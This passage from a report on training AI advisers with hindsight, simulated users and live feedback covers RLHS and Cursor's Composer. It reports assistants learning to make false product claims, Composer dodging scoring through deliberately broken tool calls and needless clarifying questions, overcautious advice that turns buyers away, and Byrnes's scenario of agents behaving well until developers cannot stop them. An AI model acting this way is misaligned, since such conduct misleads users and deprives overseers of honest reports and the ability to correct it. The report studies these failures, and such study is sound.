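A smaller bound doesn't mean that every extra step helps. Suppose an easy online course gives a reward of 1 at each of the first five steps, while the student enjoys it, and 0.2 at every later step. A demanding course gives 0.2 at each of the first five steps and 1 at every later step.

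| Horizon N | Easy course | Demanding course | Largest possible error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 0.82 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 4.65 | 3.59 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 5.25 | 6.59 | 0.13 |
| No limit | 5.28 | 6.72 | 0 |

The demanding course is better by about 1.4 points in the long run, but an evaluator who watches for ten steps still prefers the easy one. The easy course's apparent lead grows from 0.8 points at N = 0 to 3.3 points at N = 4, and the demanding course doesn't appear better until N = 16.

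The bound also depends heavily on γ, which the designer chooses. If one step is a day, γ = 0.9 means that a reward a month away counts for about 4% of its value, so a television that breaks after a year hardly affects the score. With γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 40 steps, the error can be as large as 66 points out of a maximum total of 100. A horizon that is long enough for evaluating one kind of advice may therefore be too short for another.

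The bound has no term for what the assistant says. The theorem concerns evaluators who see too little of the future, while the argument about foresight and hindsight value concerns evaluators whose expectations about the future are distorted. In practice the two problems occur together. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) says that people judge an incomplete sequence of events by mentally extending it towards likely outcomes. If so, a rater with a short horizon fills in the rest with expectations, which persuasion can influence.

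The theorem also assumes that the evaluator values the observed events correctly, apart from random noise. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but consistent ones don't. If evaluators regularly mistake a sharp 4K picture for 8K, they will approve of false claims that sharp 4K sets are 8K, no matter how long they watch.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a theorem about this kind of mistake, in a setting where an agent reports on facts that the evaluator may be unable to observe. Under the theorem, if the evaluator's errors during training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that meets the paper's definition of "robustly capable" learns to reproduce the evaluator's judgment instead of reporting the truth. Showing the evaluator consequences helps to the extent that it reveals hidden facts, but it doesn't correct an evaluator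 who misreads visible ones.

The other assumption is that the record of events is true. For a real delivery, the record must accurately report what arrived and how the buyer fared. RLHS simulates these events instead, and a longer horizon gives the simulator more steps at which to make errors. The bound covers only what the evaluator has not yet seen, so it does not limit errors in the simulated events.

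## What hindsight simulation achieved in experiments, and where the simulator limits it

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on advice about marketplace shopping, restaurants and online courses. The restaurant and course settings use the marketplace's format of three options and one firm requirement, such as a gluten-free menu.

After training, the researchers tested each assistant on 1,200 new cases, measuring the customer's satisfaction and the true utility of the customer's choice. Llama-3.1-70B, which had provided the training feedback, again played the customers.

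### Results with simulated customers

The table gives the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction and true utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Early ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Early ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
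| PPO | Partial hindsight, with the assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A score of 0.97 is equivalent to a rating of 4.94 on a five-point scale, yet at least 71% of these customers bought a product that failed the requirement. This follows from the average of −0.71, because such a product scores −1 and any other product scores at least 0.

Partial hindsight raised true utility by 0.89 points with PPO and 0.69 points with DPO. The final utility is still modest, since an assistant that sent every customer away without a purchase would score 0. But even perfect advice would average less than 1, because in some rounds no product qualifies.

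Early ratings did more damage with PPO than with DPO. A likely reason is that PPO keeps generating new answers and can find ones that the reward model scores higher, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when the simulator was the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model instead of one ten times larger. This fits the argument that a simulator's errors don't reward lying if those errors don't depend on what the assistant said. With Llama-3-8B, early ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility on restaurants and courses, while hindsight raised utility.

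Liang and colleagues also found effects beyond advice when they gave three public tests to Llama-3-8B models trained only on marketplace conversations. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect invented content in a text, the original model answered 57% of the question-answering items correctly. The model trained on early ratings answered 50% correctly, which is no better than guessing, and the RLHS model 58%. On TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding invented content was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on early ratings and 0.50 after RLHS. The RLHS model also refused to reveal private email addresses more often than the original model (71% of the time, against 62%), but its sycophancy score barely improved. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite common misconceptions, the RLHS model again scored higher than the model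 trained on early ratings.

Some of these differences are only a few points, but learning to sell televisions honestly or dishonestly did change how a model handled unrelated questions.

### Results with people

For the main human study, the researchers recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained with DPO on early ratings, and half used one trained the same way on partial hindsight. Participants chose what to ask about from a short menu and read answers that the models had written in advance. They gave one rating before learning whether their purchase met the requirement and another afterward.

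| Measure | Trained on early ratings | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share of purchases returned) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Initial ratings alone would have given a company no reason to prefer either assistant, even though the first assistant's customers returned nearly two thirds of their purchases. Initial ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. This suggests that early ratings can be informative about honest advice but become less so once the adviser has been trained to raise them.

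A hundred people rated each assistant in the study by Liang and colleagues, but they read prepared answers to the same ten scenarios, so the evidence about each model comes from only a few conversations. The very small p-values reflect differences between participants more than differences between possible conversations. The hindsight assistant did better consistently across the scenarios, which partly offsets this weakness.

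Participants also had no real need for a television and spent no money on one. They gave their second rating after reading that the set lacked 8K, and someone who has paid $1,010 for it might react differently.

### How demanding the tests were

Both assistants, Llama-2 from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024, were small even for their time, so it isn't obvious how the results would change with current models. Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as models become better at predicting consequences. But a more capable assistant would also be better at persuasion and at finding errors in the simulator.

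The outcomes were unusually easy to simulate because one feature decides whether a purchase succeeds, and the product table usually lists it. This is true even of online courses, where the score depends on the price and on whether the course has a required feature, such as a certificate, but not on whether the student finishes the course or finds a job. The experiments are good evidence that hindsight discourages false claims about features a customer can check soon after buying, but much weaker evidence about its effect on advice whose results are hard to forecast.

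Llama-3.1-70B also supplied all the training ratings. To check them, the researchers took ten training scenarios and asked 30 people per scenario which of two shops they preferred. The majority agreed with the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. A majority vote also doesn't show how divided the 30 people were.

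### Advice that stops a purchase

The human study shared partial hindsight's blind spot for people who leave without buying, since they learned nothing more before their second rating.

Suppose 100 customers visit the marketplace and a suitable television is available for 70 of them. An honest assistant sells 70 sets and sends 30 people home. An overcautious assistant tells 30 of the 70 that nothing meets their requirement, so it sells 40 sets and sends 60 people home. In both cases every buyer is content, nobody returns a set, and everyone who leaves believes that leaving was right. If every buyer gets the cheapest suitable set, true utility averages 0.70 with the honest assistant and 0.40 with the overcautious one. Neither the second ratings nor the returns would show this difference.

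This biases the assistant towards caution, because when it is unsure about a product, discouraging the customer is less risky. Comparing two shops during training does not prevent this bias if both assistants turn the buyer away.

A real shop could look for such cases by taking a random sample of departing customers and investigating the options they had rejected. Even this check is impossible for larger decisions, such as whether to take a degree.

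### Harms missing from the simulation

Buyers can also suffer harms that the simulation leaves out. The marketplace simulator reports whether the chosen product has the required feature. If an assistant pressed a customer into buying an 8K television they couldn't afford, the simulation would still show a successful purchase. The evaluator can't penalise a debt missing from the simulated outcome, and a longer hindsight horizon helps only if the simulator includes that debt.

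In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model search for such harms. The model reads a question and a draft answer, then lists events that could follow if people acted on the answer, events that could follow from those, and so on. It gives each event a rough likelihood, time frame and severity. For the most important events, it identifies the groups affected and describes how they would fare. The assistant uses these descriptions to revise its answer. DPO can then train it to give such answers without running the simulation each time.

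The researchers used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm, and had a person check them. They report an improvement of more than 20% on these prompts. On three existing safety tests, the revised answers won more than 70% of comparisons with strong alternatives on average. These tests evaluated only the answers, so they don't show whether the predicted events would have happened.

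This method also lacks the separation that RLHS relies on. The model that predicts events reads the assistant's answer, so an answer that plays down a risk could produce a more optimistic forecast. The answer can't simply be left out, because the model has to predict its effects. A developer could reduce the problem by giving the model a neutral summary of the recommendation instead.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

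A different group of methods looks ahead only as far as the end of the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by having a model play the user for the next few turns:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of [task score − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score]

The task score compares the final result with a reference, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. Length is the amount of text the user reads and writes, and λ sets its weight. The judge, another model, rates how engaging the conversation was.

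Clarifying questions often score badly under ordinary ratings because they don't answer anything yet. This reward gives them credit if they lead to a better result a turn or two later. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model removes common words without asking whether the user wants that. The trained model asks first and produces a correct program. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between better results and the computation needed. In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

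This addresses impatience rather than persuasion. After the false claim about the television, the simulated buyer would probably reply that B sounds perfect, and the conversation would end quickly and pleasantly. A task score could catch the lie if the developer already knew that C was the right purchase, but most requests for advice, unlike mathematics problems, don't come with a reference answer.

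### How closely simulated users match people

Both RLHS and CollabLLM need a model to play the user, and in 2026 several groups tested how realistic such models are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight. The same AI agent served both groups and succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Simulated customers were more polite, volunteered more information and seldom got angry. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

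The simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher by 18% of the rating scale. RLHS is partly protected from this because its evaluator compares two conversations, so generosity that applies equally to both cancels out. However, any extra credit given for a confident or friendly manner would not cancel out.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined decisions about spending real money. Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 led to a payment. At up to three points in a conversation, Chen gave a model everything said so far and had it write the parent's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages.

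Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Meanwhile, 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones showed the parent considering a purchase. In one case, the real parent wrote only that they were busy, while the simulated parent asked about the price. The gap was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the offer.

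Telling the simulator that it could lose interest nearly removed the average error but didn't help it predict who would lose interest. The simulator then portrayed the parents who eventually paid as too reluctant. Chen studied single messages in one unusual market, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Such a customer makes pressure look safer in hindsight simulation than it is. If a pitch leads to a bad purchase, the simulated consequences can still reveal the problem. But if the same pitch would have driven away a real customer whom the product suited, the simulation shows a sale and a satisfied buyer. Refusals are too rare in the simulation, and those that occur are uninformative because there is no hindsight for people who leave.

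Training simulators on human conversations may help. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants that differed only in their simulated user, then had 283 people compare them on writing tasks. The assistant trained with an ordinary model told to act as a user won 51% of comparisons with its untrained version, not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58%. On a separate automated test, larger simulators produced better assistants only if the simulators had been trained on real messages.

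Wu and colleagues also used an ordinary model told to act as a user, yet found clear benefits in tests with people. One difference is that their reward included a comparison with a reference solution, whereas Suh and colleagues relied entirely on model judges. That comparison may compensate for an unrealistic simulated user.

*MIMESIS* (2026) supports the case for training simulators on human data. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator learned partly from human conversations, and agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held for all nine users in the evaluation, though all of them were simulated. Human data doesn't guarantee realism in every task, however. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 for similarity to people. On customer service, UserLM-8B scored 62 and the best ordinary model scored 76, even though UserLM-8B was built in much the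 same way as Suh and colleagues' successful simulator. Zhou and colleagues suspect that UserLM-8B was poor at following the detailed instructions of those tasks.

### Agents that learn the simulator's mistakes

An inaccurate simulator does more damage in training than in a one-off test, because reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour the simulator overrates. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated users often agree with a model's errors, which lets an agent earn approval without completing the task.

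*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a way to generate practice tasks for AI agents. The researchers trained an agent with a simulated user whose replies varied little. The agent's training reward rose quickly and stayed high, but its performance with a different model as the user first improved and then declined as training continued. More varied simulated users reduced the problem.

Suh and colleagues found a similar gap. When the ordinary model simulated the user, the assistant trained with that model scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator scored 88.7. When the realistic simulator was used instead, the scores fell to 72.9 and 82.5. Testing an assistant with simulators it wasn't trained with therefore takes little work and can detect some of this exploitation, but it won't detect errors that all the simulators share.

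*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines the problem. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks one way of behaving above another that does better in the real world. The simulator that put the chance of B having 8K at 95%, when the true figure was 30%, fits this definition because it ranks selling B above selling C. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large enough range of possible behaviours.

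It also derives a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. In the theorem behind RLHS, by contrast, a longer horizon always reduces the largest possible error from unseen rewards. That theorem leaves out errors in the simulated events, so looking further ahead can make the feedback worse beyond some point.

Preference training can damage a simulator too. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a language model that predicted whether a push would be dangerous, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. After training on comparisons, the model assigned 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occurred in the conditions tested, and it withheld safe pushes. Training on observed outcomes kept that probability at or below 1.4 points. The result comes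 from one narrow task, but it is a reason to be cautious about using a chatbot as its own simulator, since most chatbots have had preference training.

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes how researchers repaired a simulator used to train a humanoid robot to pick up a box. The control program had learned that moving the hand into a lifting pose made the simulated box jump into its grasp. The researchers ran the flawed program on the real robot, recorded what happened and used the recordings to correct the simulator. Doing the same for an advice system would mean letting some customers follow the flawed advice and recording how they fared. Liang and colleagues turned to simulation to avoid harming people in this way.

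## Training on what users did and reported afterwards

A developer whose product is already in use can avoid a simulator's errors by learning from real users. The product records what people do after each answer, and the developer turns those records into rewards. But real users suffer the consequences of any bad answers.

### How Cursor trains its coding agent

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer, which reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on live use. AI developers usually train such agents on simulated programming tasks. These simulations can closely reproduce a programmer's computer, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to simulate.

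One training cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how programmers respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse.
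5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. As a result, the data nearly always come from the same version that is being trained. Training on older data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to see progress.

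Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. Edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company gives no underlying rates or margins of error, so it's hard to tell how much programmers gained.

Some records of behaviour don't show outcomes. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a simpler system, which suggests code as the programmer types. It counts pressing the Tab key as acceptance and ten seconds without pressing it as rejection. The programmer hasn't run the code yet, so this is foresight feedback, even though no one gives a rating.

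An edit that stays in the code is better evidence because the programmer has had a chance to try it. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, too soon to reveal a bug that appears a month later. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users would judge a finished result.

### When the agent avoids being scored

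Cursor found two cases in which Composer earned more reward by producing nothing that could be scored. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. In one case, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

A discarded example has no direct effect on training, but each penalised failure makes a genuine attempt at similar tasks less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so other responses, including broken calls, become more likely.

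In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

A small example shows why avoiding hard tasks can raise an agent's score. Suppose the agent receives 50 easy tasks, on which it succeeds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it succeeds 20% of the time. A success adds 1 to its score, a failure subtracts 1, and an unscored task adds 0.

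| Behaviour | Tasks solved | Success rate on scored tasks | Average reward per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every task | 55 | 55% | 0.10 |
| Avoids the hard tasks | 45 | 90% | 0.40 |

If the chance of success is q, an attempt scores 2q − 1 on average, so the agent scores higher by avoiding tasks where q is below 50%. Avoiding them improves its record even though it solves ten fewer tasks.

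Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, so attempting even a hard task, which earns −0.6 on average, would score better. A fixed penalty would work less well for questions because it would also discourage useful ones. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it, but has not published the new formula. Another option is to delay the score until the user has answered and the agent has finished the task. CollabLLM does something similar with simulated users.

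In both cases, the agent influenced whether there was an outcome to score. An adviser could do the same by declining difficult questions, sending people to a professional, or giving advice too vague for any result to contradict. The overcautious shop assistant in the previous section benefited in the same way. None of this requires tampering with the record, which correctly shows that nothing happened.

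Sometimes doing nothing is the right choice. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Cursor used similar training for Tab, its code completion tool, which then made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and programmers got about as much useful code with fewer interruptions. In the example above, the success rate also rose, but the number of solved tasks fell. Developers can tell these cases apart by dividing successes by all requests, including those that received no score.

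### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the agent can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively alerts the developers to a flaw in the training system.

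Live training also removes the difference between the training environment and the real one. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it.

The two failures only partly support the argument about users. A programmer would probably notice a broken tool call or an unnecessary question and be annoyed, but the original rules didn't penalize the model for either. Cursor's engineers found the problem with questions by monitoring the rate of edits.

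Programmers can also catch mistakes more easily than most users, because they can run the code. Someone who buys television B for its promised 8K resolution, but can't tell 8K from 4K, won't report the mistake if the promise was false.

### Users who never report

Some users who discover a problem never mention it. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2008) call it reporting bias when people are more likely to report some kinds of outcome than others.

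Buyers on eBay often leave no negative feedback after a bad purchase. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) gives figures for 44 million American transactions in October 2011. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them but opened a formal dispute over 1%, so at least 61% of the disputed purchases received no negative feedback. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, explain that some sellers respond to public complaints with harassing emails or threats of lawsuits, which can discourage buyers from complaining. Buyers who leave no feedback are therefore more likely than average to have had a bad experience.

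This bias can make a worse adviser look better. Suppose two assistants each advise 100 buyers who need an 8K television, and 30% of sets like B have 8K. The careful assistant recommends C, which is known to have 8K. Its buyers are all satisfied but give four stars out of five because C was fairly expensive. The reckless assistant tells everyone that B has 8K. Thirty buyers get a bargain and give five stars. The other 70 get a set that doesn't meet their need and stop using the service without leaving a rating.

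| Measure | Careful assistant | Reckless assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a suitable set | 100 | 30 |
| Average true utility | 0.91 | −0.40 |
| Average of the ratings received | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Average if disappointed buyers had given one star | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Positive ratings per 100 buyers | 100 | 30 |

The reckless assistant gets the higher average because the people its advice harmed are missing from the data, even though every buyer gave an honest rating after the television arrived. Surveying only users who come back would cause the same problem, since disappointed users are less likely to return.

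Nosko and Tadelis propose dividing a seller's positive ratings by all its transactions, as in the table's last row. This measure works if satisfied customers of different sellers are about equally likely to leave a rating. An assistant could undermine the measure by asking for a rating only when a customer sounds pleased.

A company could instead contact a random sample of users and work hard to get replies. If 30 out of 100 users report success and the rest don't reply, the true success rate among the 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. If 90 of the 100 reply, the range due to missing answers shrinks to 10 percentage points.

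Neither remedy helps when users don't know the advice was wrong, as with the Claude users who acted on false beliefs without regret. To detect these cases, someone has to check the facts independently, for example by looking up the set's model number.

### Learning from the next message

Chatbot companies already have many user reactions to answers, in the messages users send next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.51% of messages, users tried again and added a correction, clarification or other feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

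This is the opposite of the pattern on eBay. A user loses little by complaining to a chatbot and may get a better answer, but gains nothing by praising it. The direction of reporting bias depends on what people gain or lose by reporting, so a rule for interpreting silence in one product may be wrong in another.

Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. For mathematics, they used simulated users who pointed out where a solution went wrong without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

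Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from follow-up messages without rewriting the answer. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original answer had it known what the user would say:

score of a word = log [P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation alone)]

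Suppose a user asks for only YES or NO, the assistant answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model is less likely to write the extra words. If the probability of one of those words falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its score is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. If the user's next message changes the subject instead, most scores stay near zero.

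The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. This raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly selected conversations instead raised it to 50.7% but lowered the model's score on difficult mathematics and programming questions from 14.0 to 13.4.

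Users usually send their next message before they see the consequences of the advice. If a buyer replies that B sounds perfect, nothing in the reply leads the model to give the false claim a low score. If the buyer came back a week later and wrote that B had turned out to be a 4K set, the calculation would penalise the claim. The method can therefore use hindsight only if the user returns to the conversation and reports what happened. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users' messages may reward misleading or unsafe answers, which the method can't distinguish from good ones.

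An agent that uses tools gets feedback on some consequences of its actions sooner. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate model reads whatever follows each action, such as a user's reply, a test result or an error message. It rates the action several times as good, bad or neutral, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the same model also writes a short hint about what the agent should have done. The system adapted to individual users' preferences within about ten sessions, though the users were simulated.

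In many conversations, the user never replies to the AI's answer. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the selected collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues started from ended after one answer. For requests without feedback, Jin and colleagues use a reward model instead of an observed reaction. The model predicts what the user would prefer, based on a summary of that person's earlier conversations.

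Even when users write again, their opinion may be hard to infer. The reward rule in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats users as more satisfied if they carry on without complaining or repeating a preference. So if a buyer believed the claim about B and went on to ask about delivery, the rule would count that in the claim's favour. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that people don't always express their evaluation in the next message. It trains simulated users on real conversations to produce a private evaluation of each answer as well as a reply. The simulated users' ratings matched human judgments better than the ratings of ordinary models told to act as users.

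Explicit feedback can mislead too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with harmful requests that it should have refused. The researchers also had a stronger model write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, then trained a smaller model on them. With WildChat data, when the stronger model was given the complaints, one small model's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 on a test of short questions but fell from 27.97 to 23.38 on a test of longer, more detailed requests. One possible reason for the lower score is that the model learned to guess at unstated wishes when it should have followed the instructions.

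In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such overgeneralisation by splitting each user message into parts. Corrections that any good answer would need change the model's default behaviour. Optional requests, such as explaining something with a kitchen analogy, train a separate component that decides when a similar refinement would help. Unrelated or unclear remarks change nothing. This method helps the model decide how widely to apply a complaint, but it can't identify problems that the user didn't mention.

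### Rewards from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that AI systems be rewarded mainly for the consequences of their actions. It contrasts these "grounded" rewards with "prejudgement", in which a person rates an action without seeing its effects. For example, an expert who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging it, whereas a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake and reported how it tasted.

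Their main argument is about ability rather than persuasion. If an expert decides which actions are good, the expert's understanding limits what the agent can achieve, because the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. An agent that learns from results can discover that an unpromising recipe makes an excellent cake. The same reasoning applies to advice that sounds good but works badly, since the results can show that the expert overvalued it.

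Silver and Sutton's "grounded" signals include exam results and heart rate, but also sales, visits and likes. A reward can therefore be grounded in their sense and still favour persuasion, as a reward for television sales would.

Silver and Sutton propose that a user state a goal, such as getting fitter, and that a neural network combine relevant signals, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, into a reward. The combination would then change according to the user's satisfaction, so the system would not be maximising one fixed measurement. They argue that this would let people correct a bad reward gradually, before it did great damage, though they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

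Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a capable agent could pressure or manipulate the user into saying they are satisfied. Byrnes argues that if every available combination of signals rewards dangerous behaviour, a system for choosing among those combinations can't find a safe one.

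Silver and Sutton rely on people noticing problems and correcting the reward. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Cursor's two repairs are examples. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and plan to avoid it, for instance by behaving well until its developers can no longer stop it.

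This prediction is about future agents whose motives come almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Byrnes considers current language models less dangerous in this respect because most of their behaviour comes from human writing. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers will keep seeing failures in time to correct them. Cursor could correct Composer's excessive clarifying questions because Composer did nothing to hide the falling rate of edits.

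## The cost of waiting, and the luck in outcomes

Cursor can retrain its coding agent several times a day because programmers usually react to an edit within an hour. Most advice takes longer to prove right or wrong. A patient may need a week to recover, and a student may need years to find out whether a course led to a job. A longer hindsight horizon reduces the error from ignoring later rewards, but each result arrives later and chance has more time to affect it.

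### What a developer loses by waiting

Cursor could run its five-hour training cycle about 1,750 times a year. If each cycle had to wait 30 days for results, it could run only 12. The developer could still update the model every day, but the results would come from advice that an older version gave a month earlier. Suppose the old version recommended television B to half its customers and the current one recommends it to one in a hundred. Half of today's results would then be about a recommendation the assistant now rarely makes, and the developer would learn little from today's results about what it recommends instead.

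Meanwhile, users act on the advice. Suppose a new version persuades 1,000 buyers a day that B has 8K resolution, when only 30% of such sets do. By the time the first results arrive, 30,000 people have bought B, and about 21,000 of them own a set that doesn't meet their need. Releasing the new version to only 1% of buyers would cut that number to 210, but would also cut the results to ten a day. Ten a day is enough to expose a fault this large within days of the first deliveries, but smaller differences take much longer to detect.

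### How delay adds to regret

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses mathematically how much delayed feedback harms a learner's performance. Part of the analysis concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Regret is the total reward that the best single option would have earned, minus the total the learner earned. Delay is the number of rounds between a choice and its feedback.

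In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards vary randomly around an average that never changes. With K options, the expected regret satisfies

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Δ₁G₁ + Δ₂G₂ + … + Δ_K G_K

Here Δᵢ is how far option i's average reward falls short of the best option's, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results from option i that the learner is waiting for at once. If delays have an upper limit, the extra regret does too, however long the learner continues. This is because a late result is as informative as a prompt one, so the learner loses only the reward it misses by choosing worse options while it waits.

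For example, if a shop advises 100 customers a day and results take 30 days, it never has more than 3,000 results pending. If it is choosing between two assistants whose success rates differ by 5 percentage points, the delay leads to at most 150 fewer successful purchases. The careful and reckless assistants in the previous section had average utilities of 0.91 and −0.40, a difference of 1.31. If the shop were choosing between those two, the same delay could reduce total utility by up to 3,930 points.

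In an adversarial problem, rewards can follow any pattern, including one that an opponent has chosen to mislead the learner. Here Joulani and colleagues find that delay multiplies the regret. Their method runs several copies of the learner and gives a copy a new choice only after it has received feedback on its last one. A constant delay of τ rounds requires τ + 1 copies, and each copy learns from only n/(τ + 1) of the n rounds. If regret without delay grows in proportion to √n, the total becomes

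(τ + 1) × √(n / (τ + 1)) = √(τ + 1) × √n

A delay of 99 rounds therefore makes the bound ten times as large.

These are upper bounds, and the researchers had no proof that delay must do this much harm in bandit problems. Real advice probably falls between the two cases, because products and customers change, but seldom to defeat the assistant. The stochastic result assumes that delays are unrelated to outcomes. But a buyer may return a faulty television within days, while a satisfied buyer may take weeks to report anything, so the earliest results make the advice look worse than it was. The analysis also assumes a fixed set of options, but retraining a language model changes the options.

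### How many results are enough

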